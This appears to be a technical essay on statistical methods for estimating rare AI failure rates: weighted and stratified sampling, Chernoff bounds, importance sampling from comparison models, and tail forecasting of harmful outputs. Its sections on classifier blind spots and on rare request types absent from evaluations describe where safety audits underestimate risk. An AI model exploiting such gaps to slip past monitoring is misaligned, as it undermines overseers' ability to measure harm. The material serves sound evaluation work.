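| Flagged draws | Unflagged draws | Relative standard error | Added by one unflagged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29,700 | 57% | 33% |
| 6,900 | 23,100 | 24% | 43% |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 27% | 66% |
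| 29,700 | 300 | 182% | 3,300% |

The second row is the best division. It follows Neyman allocation, which makes the number of draws from each stratum proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation within it. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) derives this rule for two strata. A plain sample would need about 179,000 draws for the same precision, six times as many. The best division still takes 77% of its draws from unflagged outputs, where it should find only 0.23 failures on average, in order to measure the tenth of all failures that the classifier missed.

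In the last row, the auditor finds about 267 flagged failures. In 99.7% of samples, the auditor finds no unflagged failures, and the estimate is about 0.9 per 10,000, with an apparent standard error of only 6%. In the other 0.3% of samples, a single unflagged failure raises the estimate to about 34 per 10,000.

The estimate usually looks precise even if the classifier is poor, because most samples contain no unflagged failures. If the classifier had missed half of all failures instead of a tenth, the true rate would be 1.8 per 10,000, and 97% of samples would still contain no unflagged failures. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 59,000 unflagged draws without a failure to show that unflagged outputs add at most 0.5 per 10,000 to the prevalence. The required number of draws again grows as 1/p. Unequal sampling avoids this growth only to the extent that the auditor already knows,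 perhaps from earlier audits, that the classifier misses few failures.

### A Chernoff bound for weighted draws

The exact binomial calculation doesn't work for weighted draws, since different failures count for different amounts. The Chernoff bound does, if the weights have a limit. Let w_max be the largest weight that any failing output could have. Dividing each contribution by w_max puts it between 0 and 1, and for any x in that range exp(tx) is at most 1 + x(exp(t) − 1). Each factor in the derivation then has the same limit as before, and the sample size for M types is

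n = 3 w_max ln(2M/δ)/(ε²p₀)

Suppose the auditor flips a coin before each draw to choose between flagged and unflagged outputs. Flagged outputs then have a weight of 0.02 and unflagged ones a weight of 1.98. For the 20 types in the running example, the formula requires 1.6 million draws, twice the number for plain sampling, because it covers the case where every failure is unflagged. If 90% of each type's failures are flagged, w̄ is 0.216, and this method actually reduces the number of draws needed almost fivefold compared with plain sampling.

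Bounds that use the variance recover part of this saving. Under Bernstein's inequality, which assumes a known variance, the coin-flip design needs 292,000 draws and plain sampling needs 624,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proves a bound that uses the sample variance, so it tightens when the sampling scheme finds failures efficiently, though it still depends on the largest possible weight.

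### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run the daily weighted sample that Dobi and colleagues describe for more than a year. The prevalence it estimates is a share of views, so an item with a million views matters more than one with ten. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

viewsᵛ · (scoreᵍ + κ)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and items without one get a substitute, such as the day's median. The small positive constant κ gives even items with a score near zero some chance of selection. The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1.

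The sampler needs only one pass through the day's content. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and divides −ln(U) by the item's value in the formula above. It keeps the items with the smallest results. Risky and popular items tend to get small results.

The score decides only which items enter the sample. A separate model labels them, and the estimate corrects for each item's probability of being drawn by dividing by it, so a worse score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, severely degrading the score widened the 95% interval by 63% but left the bias below 0.3%. In production, sampling by risk score as well as views yielded 6.0 to 11.4 times as many violating items in three policy areas for the same number of labels.

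Raising g too far makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 10,000 draws from 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. Raising g from 0 to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. At g = 4, about 20% of sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at g = 1. A few low-score items with very large weights dominated every estimate, as the unflagged failure did in the two-stratum example. The floor could not prevent this, because κ was only one in a million. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest g that finds enough violations.

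One sample also supports many breakdowns. For each sampled item, Pinterest stores the number of views by country, by age of content and by part of the site, such as search or the home feed. An analyst can then estimate the violation rate in one country without new labels by replacing each item's total views with its views in that country. But all these breakdowns concern one policy. Pinterest chooses the exponents and the label budget separately for each policy. Budgets are typically 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

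### Weights that help one failure type and hurt another

An auditor who wants to estimate the rates of 20 failure types from one sample can't choose separate sampling weights for each type. Suppose a classifier looks for violent content and flags 1% of outputs. It catches 90% of the answers that help with violence, but invented sources are as common in flagged outputs as in the rest. The table shows how many draws are needed for a given precision, as a multiple of the number needed with plain sampling.

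| Share of draws from flagged outputs | Help with violence | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 |
| 23% | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 9.8 |

At 23%, the auditor needs a sixth as many draws as under plain sampling to estimate the rate of violence, but about 27% more to estimate the rate of invented sources. At 90%, the estimate for invented sources needs almost ten times as many draws, and even the estimate for violence is no better than under plain sampling, because the tenth of cases the classifier missed have very large weights.

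Drawing a separate sample for each type avoids the conflict but gives up the benefit of checking each output for all 20 types. The auditor can keep that benefit by mixing plain sampling with 20 other schemes, one for each type. For each draw, the auditor uses plain sampling with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks one of the 20 schemes uniformly at random, so each scheme is used with probability 1/40. The auditor then weights each output using its overall probability of being drawn under the mixture, whichever scheme drew it.

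The mixture limits every weight in two ways. Because it includes plain sampling, each output keeps at least half its probability under plain sampling, so no weight exceeds 2. Each type's own scheme also supplies a fortieth of the draws, so no weight exceeds 40 times its value under that scheme alone. No type therefore needs more than about twice as many draws as under plain sampling, and a type whose own scheme would reduce the draws needed by a factor of 400 still gets a reduction of at least a factor of 10. A scheme that would achieve a reduction of less than a factor of 20 on its own might do no better in the mixture than the first limit guarantees.

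*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits Hesterberg with this defensive mixture, in which the original distribution is a fixed component. Giving the other schemes equal shares is simple but often inefficient. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) reports about a 25-fold gain from optimising the shares in a rare-event example with 108 schemes and a defensive component.

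*Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling* (2015) gives each item the highest selection probability that any single objective would give it. The resulting sample is good enough for every objective and no larger than the separate samples combined. The basic guarantee covers each estimate separately, and guaranteeing all of them at once usually requires a larger sample, as it does under the union bound.

### The Karp–Luby sampler

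Sometimes the goal is to estimate the chance that at least one of several rare events happens. Adding their separate chances gives the union bound, which is too high if the events overlap. Richard Karp and Michael Luby developed a sampler in the 1980s that corrects for the overlap. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2018) analyses its accuracy.

Let P₁ to P_J be the known probabilities of J events, and let B be their sum. The sampler picks an event with probability proportional to its Pⱼ, then draws a random case in which that event happens. It counts the number S of the J events that happen in that case and records B/S. The average of the recorded values estimates μ, the probability that at least one event happens.

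Dividing by S removes the double counting. A case with three events can enter the sample through any of them, so it comes up three times as often as a case with one event, and it counts for a third as much. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is at most

μ(B − μ)/n

Plain sampling has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n, so the gain is large whenever B is small. If the events almost never overlap, B is close to μ and the variance is close to zero. Owen and colleagues also show that, whatever the overlap, the relative standard error is at most

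√((J + 1/J − 2)/(4n))

This formula does not depend on how rare the events are. For 20 events, about 70 draws are enough to estimate μ to within 50% at 95% confidence, by the normal approximation, even if μ is one in a billion. In a model of the Polish electricity grid with 5,772 constraints that could fail, Owen and colleagues estimated a failure probability below 10⁻²² with a relative standard error of 0.24% from 10,000 draws.

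The sampler cannot replace an audit, because it needs the probability of each event and a way to draw cases in which that event happens. In an audit, those probabilities are the 20 prevalences that the auditor is trying to find. Using estimates instead carries their errors into the result. If each estimated prevalence is within 50% of the truth, the average result for the union is also within 50%, but drawing more cases does not reduce that error.

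The sampler is more useful with filters whose rates are known exactly. A computer can run 20 keyword filters over a whole log and count the outputs each one flags. Suppose the shares of the log they flag add up to 1%. The auditor draws flagged outputs by the Karp–Luby method, checks each for all 20 failure types, and counts a failure as 0.01/S, where S is the number of filters that flagged that output. No weight exceeds 0.01, so the Chernoff formula gives about 8,000 draws for the running example instead of 802,000. If the log is small enough to remove duplicates, drawing evenly from all flagged outputs works at least as well. Either way, the guarantee covers only failures that at least one filter flags, so the auditor must sample the unflagged outputs to learn about the rest.

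### Sampling answers from a comparison model

These methods choose among existing outputs, but an auditor with access to the model can also generate answers to a given request in a way that makes failures more common. *Importance sampling* for language models draws answers from a comparison model that fails more often than the tested model. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write, so the auditor can weight each sampled answer by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the comparison model.

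*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that sampling that favours likely failures needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results. It could estimate harm rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas a plain sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage for the rarer of the two.

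The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per request, leaving out requests whose samples contained no failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain only one failure on average, so they are too few to directly check estimates such as 1 in 8 million.

The estimator is unbiased as long as the comparison model can produce every answer that the tested model can, but its weights may be enormous. If the tested model were 10% more likely than the comparison model to choose each word of a 300-word answer, that answer's weight would be more than a trillion. A comparison model that fails in a different way causes the same problem. Suppose that when giving bad legal advice, the tested model mostly invents deadlines, while the comparison model mostly invents court cases. Most samples would contain no invented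 deadlines, so their estimates would look precise but be far too low.

An auditor could generate half of the answers with the tested model itself, which limits the importance weights to 2 and restores the Chernoff guarantee. But without further knowledge of those weights, the guarantee requires twice as many samples as plain sampling. The 10- to 20-fold saving is therefore an experimental result for particular models and requests. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and their method needs access to the model's parameters.

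For still rarer events, importance sampling can find no failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that a small model's most likely next token is a particular one, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu used *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the cases closest to failure, copies them and varies the copies. Their version works on the model's internal activity and uses a fitted approximation of how that activity is distributed, so errors in the approximation bias the result.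 It had less bias than the strongest existing method, which tended to overestimate, but the existing method could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before choosing an estimator.

### Forecasting the worst requests

Weighted sampling requires some observed failures, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures from an evaluation in which none may have occurred. For each request in the evaluation, they measure the probability q that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. Even a request that the model refuses nearly every time has some probability of producing that behaviour. They then forecast the highest q among the much larger number of requests the model will receive after release.

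The forecast rests on an assumption about the top of the distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. The assumption is that, for high enough scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that one request in n exceeds is then the ψ at which aψ + b equals ln(1/n). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that many distributions have tails of roughly this shape, but it does not show how far into the tail one must go before the line is accurate.

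On this assumption, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln q for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a harm probability q of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15.

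Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of 10 must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

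*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also makes a second forecast, closer to prevalence, of the share of requests whose harm probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, when few or no requests in the evaluation exceed it. These forecasts were off by a factor of six to seven on average. Some error of this size is unavoidable with ten scores, because even if the tail is perfectly straight, they determine its slope only to within about 32%. Extrapolating to a share 1,000 times smaller turns that into an error of about a factor of nine.

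In their largest tests, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to about 1,000 times as many requests as they evaluated. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would take millions or billions of requests. They also drew the evaluation and deployment requests from the same distribution, so they did not test what happens when users change their requests in response to the model.

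### When the forecast is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from having only a few high scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. Another comes from curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line predicts and too low if they rise faster. The most dangerous part comes from a rare kind of request that is absent from the evaluation but present in deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low.

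Suppose one request in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. An evaluation of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the line describes only ordinary requests. A deployment of a million requests would contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast based on ordinary requests can succeed if the model's behaviour on them reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

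They found forecasts that were too low on real data. They took user prompts from WildChat that carried a toxicity label and measured the probability that each of eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the extrapolation was only about eightfold.

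Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In an experiment where prompts tried to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training can make the risk score a worse measure of actual harm, so they recommend testing trained models with measurements not used in the training.

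### Guarantees and records of accuracy

The Chernoff bound for weighted draws holds at any sample size because the auditor sets the draw probabilities and can prove a limit on the weights. The Karp–Luby sampler has proven error limits for the same reason. The tail forecast has no comparable guarantee. By the rule of three, an evaluation of 1,000 requests cannot rule out an unseen kind of request that makes up 0.2% of traffic, and the forecast concerns requests far rarer than that. The evidence for the forecast comes from experiments, including those on WildChat.

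Extrapolation can come with a guarantee if the shape of the whole distribution is known. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) derives the sample sizes. If every output has a risk score, the scores follow an exponential distribution exactly, and a failure is any output scoring above a high threshold, the paper's formula gives about 3,600 draws for one failure type at the floor, compared with 443,000 from the Chernoff bound for plain counting. At a prevalence of one in a million, the figures are about 8,300 and 44 million, because the formula's sample size grows with the square of ln(1/p), where p is the prevalence.

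The advantage can disappear under weaker assumptions. Ahn and colleagues also studied heavy-tailed data, for which extreme value theory gives the tail's shape but not its parameters. Even when the data had exactly that shape, a widely used fitting method needed more samples than plain counting for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. Jones and colleagues assume a different kind of tail, so this result doesn't directly measure the error of their forecasts. But for heavy-tailed scores at the running example's floor of one in 10,000, an auditor who can draw enough samples may do better by counting failures than by fitting a curve.
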